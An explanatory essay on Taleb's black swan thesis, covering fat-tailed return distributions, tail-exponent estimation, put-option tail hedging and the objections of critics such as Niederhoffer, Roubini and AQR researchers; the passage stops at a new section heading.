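# Taleb's Black Swan Thesis and Whether Investors Can Profit from Unforeseeable Crises

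## The black swan thesis and the case against it

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a writer and former options trader, uses "black swan" to mean an event that surprises the observer, has a very large effect, and seems predictable in hindsight. He brought the idea to a general public in *Fooled by Randomness* (2001), a book about luck in trading, and extended it to history, science and technology in *The Black Swan* (2007). His examples include the First World War, the rise of the personal computer and the attacks of 11 September 2001. The idea particularly interested investors because Taleb drew practical advice from it. He argued that if a few extreme events decide long-run results and nobody can say when they will come, investors should stop trying to forecast them and hold positions that gain from them. Some of his opponents reply that there are adequate warning signs before crises. Others accept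 that crises come as a surprise but object that protection against them costs more than it returns.

"Black swan" was an old European byword for something that did not exist, until Dutch sailors saw black swans in Western Australia in 1697. In *Few and Far Between*, Taleb uses the episode to show that one sighting can overturn a belief that every earlier observation had seemed to confirm. Philosophers call this the problem of induction, and it is much older than Taleb. He adds an emphasis on how large the consequences of such errors can be. Unlike a wrong belief about the colour of birds, a wrong belief about how far a market can fall may ruin a bank.

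### The turkey and the butcher

Taleb's best-known illustration is a turkey. A farmer feeds the bird every day for 1,000 days, and each meal gives it more reason to think that the farmer means well. Laplace's rule for the chance that an unbroken run continues (add one to the number of successes, then divide by the number of trials plus two) gives a chance of 1,001 in 1,002, or 99.9 per cent, of a meal on day 1,001. That day the butcher kills the turkey. The slaughter is a black swan for the turkey but not for the butcher, who knew it was coming.

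Whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. Taleb makes this point about 11 September, which surprised nearly everybody except the people who planned it. This makes the thesis harder to test, because no list of black swans can hold for all observers. Studies of market data have to use a stand-in, usually very large price falls, and some of these surprised fewer people than others.

The thesis also risks being circular, because a crisis that takes people by surprise counts in its favour, while one that somebody saw coming is excluded from the category. Hindsight makes it even harder to tell which crises were surprises, since people who were surprised tend to remember having expected them. Taleb argued in the online magazine Edge in 2004 that this bias stops people from learning properly from the past.

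Taleb's comments on the Arab Spring, the wave of revolts that began in Tunisia at the end of 2010, show how flexible his definition is and what he thinks people can know. In a conversation published by Knowledge at Wharton, the finance professor Richard Herring asked him whether the revolts were black swans. Taleb answered that they were grey or perhaps white, because people who knew the region well could have predicted them. Herring objected that nobody could have foreseen that one man setting himself alight in a Tunisian market would lead to the revolts. Taleb agreed, and said that trying to predict the catalyst was foolish. He gave the example of an engineer inspecting a bridge, who cannot say which truck will bring it down but can say that its foundations are poor.

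Taleb thinks people can recognise fragility but cannot name the trigger or the date, which is a narrower position than "nothing can be predicted". But a judgement of fragility is itself a kind of forecast, which events may or may not bear out. In the same conversation, Taleb named Saudi Arabia and Syria as countries whose long calm hid the risk of an explosion. Syria slid into civil war that year. Saudi Arabia, which he called the most unstable place of all, kept its monarchy through the Arab Spring. Such judgements are hard to score because a forecast without a date can always come true later.

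### Mild and wild randomness

The thesis also rests on a contrast between two kinds of quantity. If a man weighing 225 kilograms joins 1,000 people whose average weight is 75 kilograms, he adds 0.3 per cent to their total weight. If somebody with 100 billion dollars joins 1,000 people who own 100,000 dollars each on average, the newcomer holds 99.9 per cent of their combined wealth. In *The Black Swan* Taleb calls the domain of the first kind Mediocristan and that of the second Extremistan. He and the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot also wrote of "mild" and "wild" randomness.

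Statisticians say that the wild sort of randomness has a fat-tailed distribution, meaning that extreme values turn up far more often than they would under the normal distribution, or bell curve, which fits things like human height quite well. Share prices have fat tails, and hardly anyone in the dispute denies it. How fat the tails are, and how they affect estimates from past data, is much less settled.

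Calm is a poor guide to safety in a wild domain, and Taleb's favourite illustration is a comparison of governments. He told Herring that Italy had changed regime some 60 times since the war without much consequence, while Saudi Arabia and Syria had kept the same rulers for about 40 years. He regarded the Italian turnover as noise and thought the Arab stability hid growing pressure. He thought bank portfolios hid risk in the same way. Before 2008, economists spoke of a "Great Moderation", a lasting decline in economic volatility, and banks' results looked stable until the losses came.

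### Three claims that can come apart

Taleb usually presents the investor's version of all this as one line of thought. It contains three separate claims, though, and any of them could be true while another is false:

- **Dominance.** A few extreme events decide long-run results in markets.
- **Unpredictability.** Nobody can forecast when those events will come or put a reliable probability on them.
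- **Payoff.** Positions that gain from such events therefore pay, either alone or by improving the whole portfolio around them.

Hurricanes show dominance without complete unpredictability, since a handful of storms do most of the damage but forecasters see each one days before landfall. Roulette is unpredictable without dominance, since nobody can call the next spin and no single spin decides a casino's year. Household fires have both properties, since a small number cause most of the losses and no householder knows when one will start. They are a problem for the payoff claim because the average policyholder still pays in more than they get back, as the insurer has costs and wants a profit.

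The payoff claim follows only if sellers charge too little for crash protection. Taleb thinks they do because people underestimate the risk of events they have not seen recently, and sellers who rely on the bell curve will underestimate it badly. That is plausible, but if nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a crash, neither buyers nor sellers can know whether the protection is underpriced.

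Because of compounding, the second half of the payoff claim, about the whole portfolio, can hold even if protection is not cheap, as long as it is not too expensive. Suppose an investment gains 30 per cent in good years and loses 20 per cent in bad ones, with both equally likely. After one year of each, 100 dollars become 104. If a hedge costs ten percentage points in the good year and returns ten in the bad one, it makes nothing on average, but the yearly results become plus 20 and minus 10, and 100 dollars become 108. The average yearly return is 5 per cent in both cases, but the compound growth rate rises from 2.0 to 3.9 per cent, because large losses reduce compound growth disproportionately. The hedge could lose almost two percentage points a year on average and still leave this investor no worse off. Only prices and returns can show whether real hedges stay under such a limit.

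A tail hedge typically loses a little in ordinary times and gains a lot in a crash. Universa Investments, a hedge fund firm that Mark Spitznagel co-founded, specialises in these hedges. Fortune (2024) described the strategy as an attempt to profit from sharp market downturns and noted that Spitznagel employs Taleb as a scientific adviser. Taleb therefore has a commercial interest in the claim that the strategy pays off.

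### The opponents

Victor Niederhoffer had the opposite interest. He was a statistician and five-time US squash champion. His obituary, *Victor Niederhoffer pioneer of statistical arbitrage and five-time squash champion dies* (Knab, 2026), describes him as a trader who pioneered statistical arbitrage, the practice of trading many securities on small regularities in their past prices. He believed that a claim about markets is worthless until someone has tested it on data, and that some patterns that survive testing can make money.

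Malcolm Gladwell contrasted Taleb with Niederhoffer in "Blowing Up", a profile of Taleb that *The New Yorker* published in April 2002. *Embrace Black Swans to Avoid Financial Disaster, Urges Taleb*, a press review of *The Black Swan*, summed up the profile's theme as the huge and unacknowledged part that luck plays in traders' success. Gladwell began with Taleb's 1996 visit to Niederhoffer in Connecticut. Niederhoffer was then among the most successful money managers in the country, and Taleb admired him. Niederhoffer sold many options that would cost him money only if the market fell steeply. In October 1997 it did, and he lost his fund. Taleb's firm at the time, Empirica, only bought options. Its traders lost small sums on most days while waiting for a rare large gain, and Gladwell was interested in how hard people find it to live with that pattern. Taleb later complained that the profile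 had focused on a narrower and less interesting side of his idea.

The profile is a good story but weak evidence. Niederhoffer rebuilt his business and crashed again. *Lessons from Victor Niederhoffer's Life* (Ritholtz, 2026), which draws on an interview shortly after his last crash, counts three crashes in all. That record shows the danger of selling options with borrowed money, but it is less informative about whether Niederhoffer's patterns were real, since a trader can be right about a regularity and still bet too much on it. Taleb argues in *Fooled by Randomness* that a short record cannot separate skill from luck, and this applies as much to his own success in 2002 as to Niederhoffer's losses.

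Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University who had warned of the American housing collapse before it happened, also disputes the claim that crises are unpredictable. In *Crisis Economics* (2010), written with the historian Stephen Mihm, he called financial crises "white swans" because they recur in recognisable form: credit and asset prices rise quickly together, lenders and borrowers take on too much debt, and the unwinding follows a familiar course. On this view, somebody who watches credit, asset prices and debt will not be surprised. Roubini's position is closer to Taleb's than the slogans suggest, since both look for structural weakness and Taleb also speaks of white swans. But Roubini thinks an observer can tell from the build-up roughly what is coming and when to worry, while Taleb would not bet on the timing.

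Investment researchers, among them Antti Ilmanen and Cliff Asness of the fund manager AQR, raise a quieter objection. They can grant that extreme events matter and that nobody can time them, but they dispute the claim that buying protection against them is profitable. Crash protection pays out when most investors are losing money, so it is valuable to nearly everybody and unpleasant to sell. Sellers therefore charge more for it than the average payout. A buyer may sensibly accept that price for peace of mind, as a householder does with insurance, but should expect to lose money on the protection itself. This is probably the most serious objection to Taleb's advice, because it holds even if his account of the world is right.

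### How a put option works

The dispute centres on the put option, a contract that pays its owner if a price falls below a set level, the strike, by a set date. The price of the contract is the premium. Most tail hedges use out-of-the-money puts, whose strike is below the current price, so they pay only after a sizeable fall.

Suppose a share index stands at 5,000 and a two-month put with a strike of 4,000 costs 5 points. If the index ends the two months above 4,000, the put expires worthless and the buyer loses 5 points, the most he or she can lose. If the index has fallen to 3,500, the put pays the 500-point difference between the strike and the index, or 100 times what the buyer paid.

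A buyer who pays a 5-point premium every two months breaks even if one purchase in 100, or about one every 17 years, pays out 500 points. The break-even frequency is the premium divided by the payout, so it depends heavily on how far the index falls.

| Index after two months | Fall | Payout (points) | Multiple of premium | Buyer breaks even if it happens once in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,100 | 18% | 0 | 0 | never |
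| 3,900 | 22% | 100 | 20 | about 3 years |
| 3,500 | 30% | 500 | 100 | about 17 years |
| 3,000 | 40% | 1,000 | 200 | about 33 years |

Most people would call an 18 per cent fall in two months a bad crash, yet this put pays nothing at expiry after such a fall. The owner may do better by selling early, since put prices jump when traders panic. The premium matters just as much. If it were 10 points instead of 5, a fall to 3,500 would have to happen about once every eight years for the buyer to break even.

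Taleb's case for buying rests on the size of that payout. He told the podcaster Walker that it does not take a genius to see that a payoff can be large enough "to swamp the frequency". He was convinced by September 1985, when the Plaza Accord, an agreement among five governments to weaken the dollar, set off a currency move of ten standard deviations. Under the bell curve, a move that large should not happen once in the lifetime of the universe.

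A buyer cannot learn much about whether 5 points is a good price by waiting. Suppose the chance of a fall to 3,500 is one in 100 in every two-month period, independently of the others, so that the put is exactly fair. The chance that a buyer sees no payout in 17 years is then 37 per cent. If the true chance is one in 50, the put returns twice its cost on average, but 13 per cent of buyers would still go 17 years without a payout and conclude that they had wasted their money. If the true chance is one in 200, the put is a poor buy, yet 39 per cent of buyers would see at least one payout in the same period, and most of them would feel vindicated. On closing prices, the American S&P 500 index fell by more than 30 per cent within two months in 1987, 2008 and 2020. Three such falls in about 40 years seems close to the break-even rate, but a buyer would have had to hold the right put at the right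 moment, and by the autumn of 2008 puts already cost far more than they had in calmer times.

### What the price already contains

Traders often quote an option by its implied volatility instead of its premium. Implied volatility is the size of future price swings, as a yearly percentage, that matches the option's price in a standard formula. The put in the example has an implied volatility of about 28 per cent, ignoring interest. The VIX, often called the fear index, measures implied volatility for the S&P 500 over the next month, using the prices of many options. A VIX of 20 corresponds to typical swings of about 20 per cent a year, or just under 6 per cent over the month.

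Implied volatility shows how much the argument has changed since Taleb was a young trader. Before the crash of October 1987, options at every strike had roughly the same implied volatility, as they should under the bell curve. At a flat 16 per cent, a fairly ordinary figure for share indices, the example put would cost about 0.02 points. A fall to 3,500 would then pay about 20,000 times the stake, and the buyer would break even if such a fall came once in 3,400 years, which would make the put a bargain to anyone who doubted the bell curve.

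Since 1987, option sellers have charged much higher implied volatilities for low strikes. A price of 5 points is about 200 times the bell-curve value. Sellers already know that tails are fat, so more evidence of fat tails does not show that puts are cheap. Taleb's advice works only if tails are fatter than the price allows for, or if the puts benefit the portfolio as a whole.

### The advice in October 2026

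Taleb has kept to his advice through a long rise in share prices. In October 2025 *Bloomberg* reported that he was urging investors to insure against a crash, and that he saw the real danger in white swans, visible risks such as the American debt burden that most people ignore until too late. Spitznagel made similar public statements in those years. In Fortune (2025) he expected a "euphoric high" followed at some later time by a crash worse than that of 2008. An investor with a tail hedge can consistently hold both views, because the hedge is meant to let them stay in the market while it rises.

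A year later, investors disagreed about when a bubble in artificial intelligence shares would burst. In the week of the Greenwich Economic Forum in October 2026, the crypto investor Mike Novogratz called AI the biggest bubble of his lifetime but recommended buying into it, arguing that bubbles end spectacularly and this one was not yet spectacular enough. The hedge fund founder Ray Dalio, speaking in Singapore, thought the bubble was close to bursting, according to bankingnews.gr's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη, η μεγαλύτερη φούσκα της ζωής μας* (2026).

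According to InternetUA's *Насім Талеб про пастку фондового ринку та наївні інвестиції в ШІ* (2026), Taleb warned in remarks to Bloomberg Television at a forum against betting on a fall just because one seems due. Investors usually make that bet by selling borrowed shares and hoping to buy them back at a lower price, so their losses grow for as long as the market keeps rising. Taleb argued that a market can keep drawing in money and rising well after the dangers are obvious. A put buyer would lose only the premium. He added that prices tend to take the path that hurts the most participants, including hedgers, but he offered no evidence for this in that account. He also called people who buy any company connected with AI naive, since the pioneers of a technology seldom collect the profits. One of his examples was Apple, which helped create the personal computer market and then nearly went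 bankrupt, though it is an odd choice because Apple's shares later rose enormously.

The plainest version of the advice appeared on 10 October in 金融界's *“黑天鹅之父”塔勒布：股市尾部风险空前，建议投资者对冲而非预测* (2026), a Chinese report that drew on Tencent's financial news service. According to the report, Taleb held that fragility was building up behind the record highs in American shares, that the risk of an extreme fall was greater than ever before, and that investors should hedge permanently rather than bet on forecasts. These claims are in slight tension, because calling the risk unprecedented is a judgement about probability, which Taleb says nobody can make reliably for rare events. He could answer that he is judging how fragile the market is, not predicting the shock that will break it. A permanent hedge does not depend on the judgement being right this year, only on the investor being able to afford the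 premiums in the years when nothing happens. At the price in the example, an investor who followed his October 2025 advice and bought a new put every two months would have spent 30 points, or 0.6 per cent of the index, by the time Taleb repeated it.

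## What probability theory says about rare extremes

Share prices have fat tails, but how fat is still unsettled. Statisticians express the fatness with the tail exponent, α, and much of Taleb's case depends on how little we can learn about α from a market's past.

### The power-law tail

Under the bell curve, large values become rare very quickly. Statisticians measure the ordinary spread of values around their average with the standard deviation. If a share index followed the bell curve, it would fall by more than three standard deviations on one day in 741, but by more than six on only one day in a billion. A power law has a tail that thins out far more slowly:

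P(X > x) = (x₀ / x)^α

X is the size of a move and x₀ is the threshold where the tail begins. The formula gives the share of moves beyond x₀ that are also beyond x. With α = 3, an eighth of the moves beyond any level in the tail are more than twice that level, and with α = 2 a quarter are. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, illustrates a power law with α = 2 using wealth. If one person in 250 owns more than 2 million dollars, then one in 1,000 owns more than 4 million and one in 4,000 more than 8 million.

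The table compares the two curves for daily falls in an index, on the assumption that they agree about falls of three standard deviations.

| Fall larger than | Bell curve | Power law, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 1 day in 741 | 1 day in 741 (3 years) |
| 6 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 5,900 (24 years) |
| 10 | 1 in 10²³ | 1 in 27,000 (109 years) |
| 20 | 1 in 10⁸⁸ | 1 in 220,000 (870 years) |

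On 19 October 1987 the S&P 500 lost 20.5 per cent, roughly 20 times its usual daily standard deviation of about 1 per cent. Such a fall is practically impossible under the bell curve and very unlikely under the power law. The table understates the power-law probability, because real markets fall by three standard deviations more often than one day in 741.

The two curves also differ in how a disaster comes about. A business with thin-tailed losses fails after a run of bad days, whereas one with fat-tailed losses can fail in a single day. Under the bell curve, two separate three-deviation falls are about 1,850 times as likely as one six-deviation fall. Under the power law in the table, the single large fall is about 90 times as likely as the pair. Height and wealth differ in the same way. If two people have a combined height of 4.1 metres, the most likely split is 2.05 metres each. If two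 people have a combined wealth of $36 million, Taleb puts the most likely split at about $35,999,000 and $1,000.

Fat tails also mean more quiet days. About 68 per cent of values lie within one standard deviation of the average under the bell curve, but Taleb puts the figure for financial markets between 75 and 95 per cent. Moderate moves are rarer and very large ones much larger, which is one reason a calm market is weak evidence of safety.

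### How fat the tails of share prices are

The idea that prices behave this way goes back to Mandelbrot, who concluded in 1963 that returns on speculative assets (the proportional changes in their prices over some period) follow a Pareto–Lévy distribution. *Nonuniversal distributions of stock returns in an emerging market* (2010) traces the later research back to this finding. In Pareto–Lévy distributions α is below 2, so the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is infinite, and estimates of it never settle, however long the record. If returns followed one, portfolio theory, which uses variance as its measure of risk, would have no foundation.

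Researchers with far more data later found a thinner tail. In *Inverse Cubic Law for the Distribution of Stock Price Variations* (1998), the physicists Gopikrishnan and Meyer, with Luís Amaral and Eugene Stanley, studied every trade on the three main American stock markets in 1994 and 1995. For moves of two to 100 standard deviations, they estimated α at 3.10 for gains and 2.84 for losses, a pattern they called the inverse cubic law. Both values are above 2, so the variance is finite.

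The economist Xavier Gabaix, Stanley and others then proposed a cause, described in *Financial Return Distributions* (2021). Trading volume has a power-law tail with an exponent of 1.5, and a trade moves the price roughly in proportion to the square root of its size. Taking a square root doubles a tail exponent, so price moves have an exponent of 3. The fat tail in volume may come from the sizes of large investors, which also follow a power law. Other researchers blame herding, in which price changes set off more trades in the same direction. *Towards Realistic and Interpretable Market Simulations* (2025) covers both explanations.

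Estimates near 3 have turned up in many markets. Pan and Sinha, in *Inverse cubic law of index fluctuation distribution in Indian markets*, found them for Indian indices over both one minute and one day. *Estimating the tail index of Pareto-type distributions from geometric records* (2026) used daily returns on the Dow Jones index from 1985 to 2025, and its estimate was also consistent with α = 3. But the "law" is only approximate. Exponents for individual American stocks range from 2.5 to 4, which is one reason *Financial Return Distributions* rejects the word "law", and a survey of published estimates in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) reports values from 2 to 5.

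Only the tail of losses matters to somebody buying crash protection, and it may be fatter than the tail of gains. *Asymmetry in Distributions of Accumulated Gains and Losses in Stock Returns* (2025) reports far heavier tails for losses than for gains in the S&P 500 between 1980 and 2024, though some earlier tests found no significant difference.

### Why past averages mislead

For a power-law quantity, the average of its p-th powers is finite only if p is smaller than the exponent α. At α = 3, the mean (p = 1) and variance (p = 2) are finite, but the average fourth power is not. Kurtosis, the usual statistical measure of fat tails, depends on the average fourth power, so the kurtosis that an analyst calculates from a price record mostly reflects whichever extreme day the record happens to contain. Taleb found that a single day, in October 1987, accounted for 79 per cent of the S&P 500's measured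 kurtosis over 56 years. For silver, a single day accounted for 94 per cent over 46 years. Under the bell curve, the largest day should account for less than 1 per cent.

Even when a distribution has a mean, that mean can be very hard to estimate. Taleb's example is the "80/20" distribution, named after the observation that a fifth of Italians owned four-fifths of the land, which has an α of about 1.13. In this distribution, 92 per cent of observations lie below the true mean. A few very large values raise the mean, and a sample of ordinary size usually contains none of them, so its average is too low. Taleb calculates that it takes about 100 billion observations to estimate this mean as accurately as 30 observations would under the bell curve.

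For a bank or a seller of options, the extreme events missing from the record are losses, so the record looks too good. *Report on the Effectiveness and Possible Side Effects*, Taleb's 2011 testimony to the US Congress, included a 2009 paper that gives the example of IndyMac, a mortgage lender that earned steady profits for years and then lost about $600 million in 2007.

Shares are a much milder case than land or wealth, so the 92 per cent figure does not apply to them. At α = 3, about 70 per cent of the values beyond the threshold lie below their mean, and the average settles fairly quickly. The variance is harder to estimate. Squaring a quantity halves its tail exponent, so squared returns have an exponent of 1.5 if α is 3 and 1.25 if α is 2.5. In Taleb's table of sample sizes, matching the accuracy of 30 bell-curve observations takes 737 observations at an exponent of 1.5 and about 1.9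 million at 1.25. These figures are for idealised distributions, so they are only a rough guide. The S&P 500 record in *On the Rank Condition of Tail Index Regressions* (2025) contains 24,114 trading days from 1929 to 2024. That may be enough to measure the market's volatility if α is 3 but not if it is 2.5.

### No typical crash

Suppose a fall has already passed some level K. Under a power law its average size is

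K × α / (α − 1)

Among moves beyond K, the chance of exceeding any larger size x is (K/x)^α. Integrating this chance over all x above K gives the average excess over K, which is K/(α − 1). The average move beyond K is then 1.5K at α = 3 and 2K at α = 2. This holds for any K in the tail, so at α = 3 falls of more than 10 per cent average 15 per cent, and falls of more than 20 per cent average 30 per cent.

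The bell curve is thin-tailed, and its values beyond six standard deviations average only about 6.2 standard deviations. Taleb (2008), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, uses human lifespans as an example of a thin-tailed quantity. A newborn girl in a rich country can expect to live to about 79. A woman who reaches 79 can expect another ten years, and one who reaches 90 another 4.7. Expected remaining years shrink with age, so there is a typical extreme age. Under a power law, the expected excess over a given level grows in proportion to that level, so extreme falls have no typical size.

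In a 2009 paper, Taleb checked this on 43 economic series, including share indices, currencies and commodities, measuring moves in units of the average absolute move. Falls of more than three units averaged 4.2, and falls of more than ten averaged 14.7. Both averages are 1.4 to 1.5 times the threshold, about what the formula gives for an α slightly above 3. Beyond 20 units the multiple rises to 1.9, but only 11 observations lie that far out. Taleb writes that moves beyond ten units average around 18, but his tables show 13.9 for rises and 14.7 for falls.

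The result matters for anyone who plans for a crash as if it had a standard size. Many banks use value at risk, a loss they expect to exceed on only, for example, one day in 100. A bank can estimate that figure correctly and still not know whether a loss beyond it will be slightly larger or ten times as large. Taleb's example is the investment bank Morgan Stanley, which predicted a credit crisis before 2008 but needed a rescue because it had not foreseen how severe the crisis would be.

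The tail exponent α also matters to put buyers. The put in the earlier example had a strike 20 per cent below an index of 5,000. If two-month falls followed a power law, the put's average payout when it paid anything would be 500 points at α = 3 and 1,000 points at α = 2.

That "if" matters because the evidence for α near 3 comes mostly from returns over minutes or days, and most puts last for weeks or months. According to the central limit theorem, sums of many independent moves with finite variance approach the bell curve. Taleb replies that at α = 3 this takes something like a million moves, and that the centre of the distribution becomes bell-shaped long before the tails do. He concluded from his 43 series that fat tails persist over longer periods.

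Taleb's own figures for the S&P 500 also partly support his opponents. Kurtosis, which is 3 for the bell curve, was 38.2 for one-day returns, 7.7 for ten-day returns and 5.1 for 66-day returns. Taleb himself argues that kurtosis is unreliable, but other evidence points the same way. In *Asymmetry in Distributions of Accumulated Gains and Losses in Stock Returns*, the power law fitted worse as the holding period grew, and the very largest multi-day moves were smaller than it implied. Two-month crashes probably cluster more around a typical size than one-day crashes do, though the bell curve still describes them badly.

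### What a small error in the exponent does

Power-law probabilities are very sensitive to the exponent α. If α is 3, a move that exceeds the threshold has a 0.1 per cent chance of being more than ten times the threshold. If α is 2.5, the chance is 0.32 per cent, so lowering the estimate of α by only 0.5 roughly triples the estimated probability of such an extreme move.

A short record cannot settle that disagreement. Forty years of prices contain about 10,000 trading days, so if the tail begins at the worst 1 per cent, the analyst has 100 tail days. The standard method of estimating α has a sampling error of roughly α divided by the square root of the number of tail observations. If the true value were 3, the error would be 0.3, and estimates anywhere between 2.4 and 3.6 would be unsurprising. Telling 3 from 2.5 with reasonable confidence would take about 144 tail days, or 57 years of prices.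 Checking whether the record contains an extreme loss would not help much either, because the chance that 40 years contain no move of ten times the threshold is 90 per cent if α is 3 and 73 per cent if it is 2.5.

These calculations understate the uncertainty in α. They assume that tail days are independent, but returns are not, and dependence makes the estimates less precise. They also assume that everybody agrees where the tail begins. *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series* (2024) estimates α for daily losses on the S&P 500 at 2.69 from the 50 largest and 2.85 from the 500 largest. *Why you should also use OLS estimation of tail exponents* (2024) puts it at about 3 for the S&P's daily moves, but its estimates shift with the part of the tail used. *Does the Power-Law Advantage in the Tails Outweigh the Global q-Gaussian Description?* (2026) points out that even with the best procedures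 for choosing the threshold where the tail begins, both the threshold and the exponent depend on the data. Researchers also disagree about whether α is constant. Einmahl, de Haan and Zhou concluded that it varies over time, while de Haan and Zhou later could not rule out a constant exponent for the S&P 500 between 1988 and 2012.

Taleb's own evidence on this is harder to interpret than he suggests. He made more than 40,000 estimates of α from samples of different economic series and reported an average error of more than 1, enough to multiply the expected size of extreme losses by more than ten. But the spread of those estimates must include real differences between variables, such as currencies and silver, as well as measurement error. In 2020 he wrote that α is one of the few things analysts can estimate fairly well, provided the data follow a power law. For a single share index with a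 long record, an error of about 0.3 is more realistic than an error of 1, though it is still enough to produce the threefold gap.

A forecaster who is unsure of α should also assume fatter tails than her best estimate implies. Suppose her best guess is 3 but she thinks 2.5 and 3.5 are equally likely. Her probability for a move of at least ten times the threshold should be the average of 0.32 and 0.03 per cent, which is 0.17 per cent, rather than the 0.1 per cent implied by her best guess. For a move of at least 100 times the threshold, the average is five times the best-guess figure. This happens because lowering α by half a point adds much more probability than raising it by half a point removes. Something similar happens with the bell curve. If the standard deviation is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2, a move of at least 5 is about 27 times as likely as it would be with a known standard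 deviation of 1.

The greatest doubt is about which kind of curve applies, and a single event can be decisive. After the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998, at least two of its partners called the market moves that ruined it a "10 sigma" event, meaning ten standard deviations. Taleb compared the chance of such a move under the bell curve, about one in 10²³, with its chance under a power law with α = 2, one in 203. On those figures, somebody who had been 99.9999 per cent sure of the bell curve beforehand should afterwards have given it a probability of about two in a million billion. The Argentine stock market's plunge on 12 August 2019 was also large enough to rule out a thin tail. Evidence against a fat tail accumulates much more slowly, and even years without a huge move cannot rule one out.

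### The fourth quadrant

Taleb used these results to map where statistics can be trusted. The map sorts decisions by whether the variable has thin or fat tails, and by whether the payoff depends only on the event happening or also on its size.

| | Payoff depends only on whether it happens | Payoff depends on how large it is |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | Casino bets: statistics works very well | Ordering food for 1,000 people: statistics works well |
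| Fat tails | A fixed-sum bet that an index will fall: errors do little harm | Bank lending, selling puts, investing with borrowed money: the fourth quadrant |

In the fourth quadrant, the result depends mostly on the size of the rare event, which is what past records are least useful for estimating. Taleb advises staying out of it. Investors cannot change the distribution of market returns, but they can change their exposure to it, for example by limiting how much they can lose. Insurance does this, and so does owning a put on the shares one holds. So does what Taleb calls a barbell. An investor who keeps 90 per cent of her money in short-term government debt and puts 10 per cent into very risky assets cannot lose much more than 10 per cent, even if the risky assets become worthless.

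The rest of his advice has the same aim. He warns against debt because a borrower can be wiped out by a fall that an investor without debt would survive. He recommends holding spare cash, which he compares to a second kidney because it looks inefficient until it is needed. He also wants investors to diversify much more widely than standard theory suggests and to distrust any risk measure based on standard deviation.

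The map treats losses and gains differently. A put buyer's payoff also depends on the size of a fat-tailed event, but the buyer can lose only the premium, so the seller bears the danger.

This advice suits anyone trying to avoid ruin, because a cap on losses protects them whether α is 2.5 or 3.5. It is less useful for judging what the cap is worth. The barbell investor, for instance, gives up most of the return on shares, and whether that is a good bargain depends on odds that Taleb thinks nobody can estimate. An investor who could not survive a 50 per cent loss may reasonably accept the lower return without knowing the odds. The argument is much weaker for a young saver who could wait out such a loss.

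### Extreme value theory and grey swans

Taleb's critics can point to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Its central theorem, due to Fisher, Tippett and Gnedenko, states that if the largest of many independent values, suitably rescaled, approaches a stable distribution as the sample grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families. For data with a power-law tail, it is the Fréchet family, with the same tail exponent α as the data. A companion theorem covers all values beyond a high threshold and, for fat-tailed data, again gives a power law. An analyst can therefore say something about extreme returns from the behavior of the tail, without knowing the whole distribution.

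This permits limited extrapolation beyond anything yet seen. At α = 3, the worst day in a record ten times as long should typically be about 2.2 times as bad. Under the bell curve, lengthening the record from 10,000 to 100,000 days makes the worst day only about 15 per cent worse. Taleb names the error of treating the worst past event as the worst possible one after the Roman poet Lucretius, who wrote of a man who takes the largest river he has seen for the largest there is. The theory instead predicts that if α is 3 and the worst day on record is a fall of 20.5 per cent, the next day to break the record should on average be a fall of about 30 per cent.

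In 2009 Taleb wrote that the theory "works better on computers than in the real world", because its answers depend on an α that nobody knows, and that it had failed completely in the financial crisis. By 2020, however, he was using it himself. He and the statistician Pasquale Cirillo applied it to deaths in wars and estimated that the true average was between 3.3 and 3.8 times the recorded one. He also tested whether record losses and gains in the S&P 500 occur as the theory assumes. If returns were independent, the index should set about ten records of each kind over about 17,000 days. It set nine for losses, which fits, and 16 for gains, which does not. He concluded that the theory can be applied at least to losses, which are what matter to investors hedging against a crash.

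Taleb calls a large, rare event a grey swan if it is consistent with the statistical properties of what came before. His example is the pound's fall after Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016, which looks extremely improbable under the bell curve but fits a power law for the currency's earlier moves. By this standard, another one-day crash on the scale of 1987 would be a grey swan to anyone who uses a power law with α near 3, and a black swan only to people who still rely on the bell curve. Taleb accepts this, and insists that black swans are about the limits of knowledge and that fat tails only make them worse. Many of the events that investors buy tail hedges against are therefore not black swans in his strict sense, because an analyst can estimate their probability, though the estimate may be several times too high or too low.

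The power law itself is also less certain than the estimates of α suggest. *Empirical Distributions of Log-Returns* compares it with the stretched exponential, a curve whose tail is fatter than the bell curve's but eventually thinner than any power law's. The stretched exponential fits better over the whole range of returns, but no better among the largest 5 per cent. The study adds that an exponent of 3 is not very useful if it describes only events that happen once a century or less often. If the stretched exponential is right, the ratio of the average move beyond K to K itself approaches 1 as K grows, so crashes would have a typical size, though only at extremes that nobody has seen. Taleb concedes that without the crash of 1987 a tail thinner than a power law's might fit the S&P 500. He answers that one such event is enough, which is a fair argument against the bell curve but a weak basis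 for choosing between two fat-tailed curves.

### What the mathematics supports

Probability theory supports dominance more than the other two claims in the investor's version of the thesis, though less than Taleb's examples suggest. In a power law with α = 1.13, the largest 1 per cent of values make up about 59 per cent of the total. At α = 3, they make up about 5 per cent of the total and about 22 per cent of the sum of the squares, on which the variance depends. A few days therefore have a very large influence on measured risk. Return histories are needed to tell whether those days also determine a long-term investor's wealth, because that depends on how gains and losses offset each other and compound.

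Probability theory partly supports the claim that crises are unpredictable. It explains why past prices cannot give a precise probability for a remote event, and why uncertainty about that probability should raise the estimate. It has no bearing on whether crises give other kinds of warning, such as rapid growth in debt, and price records can still help in judging when danger is high. When Taleb shuffled the S&P 500's daily returns into random order, much of the fat-tailed behaviour disappeared from returns over longer periods, which he attributed to the way volatile days cluster together. In his 43 series, the size of ordinary moves in one year was a good guide to their size the next year, but extreme losses in one year were not a good guide to extreme losses the next. A trader who sees a volatile week can reasonably expect more large moves but cannot know whether one of them will be a crash.

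The formulas don't support the payoff claim because they don't include the price of protection. A put that begins to pay at twice the threshold is worth nearly twice as much if α is 2.5 as it is if α is 3. At a price halfway between the two values, the put is a bargain if α is 2.5 and a poor buy if α is 3, and 40 years of data are not enough to tell which is correct. Sellers already charge for fat tails, may well use power laws to set prices, and can charge extra for not knowing α.

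## How much of long-run returns comes from a few days and a few stocks

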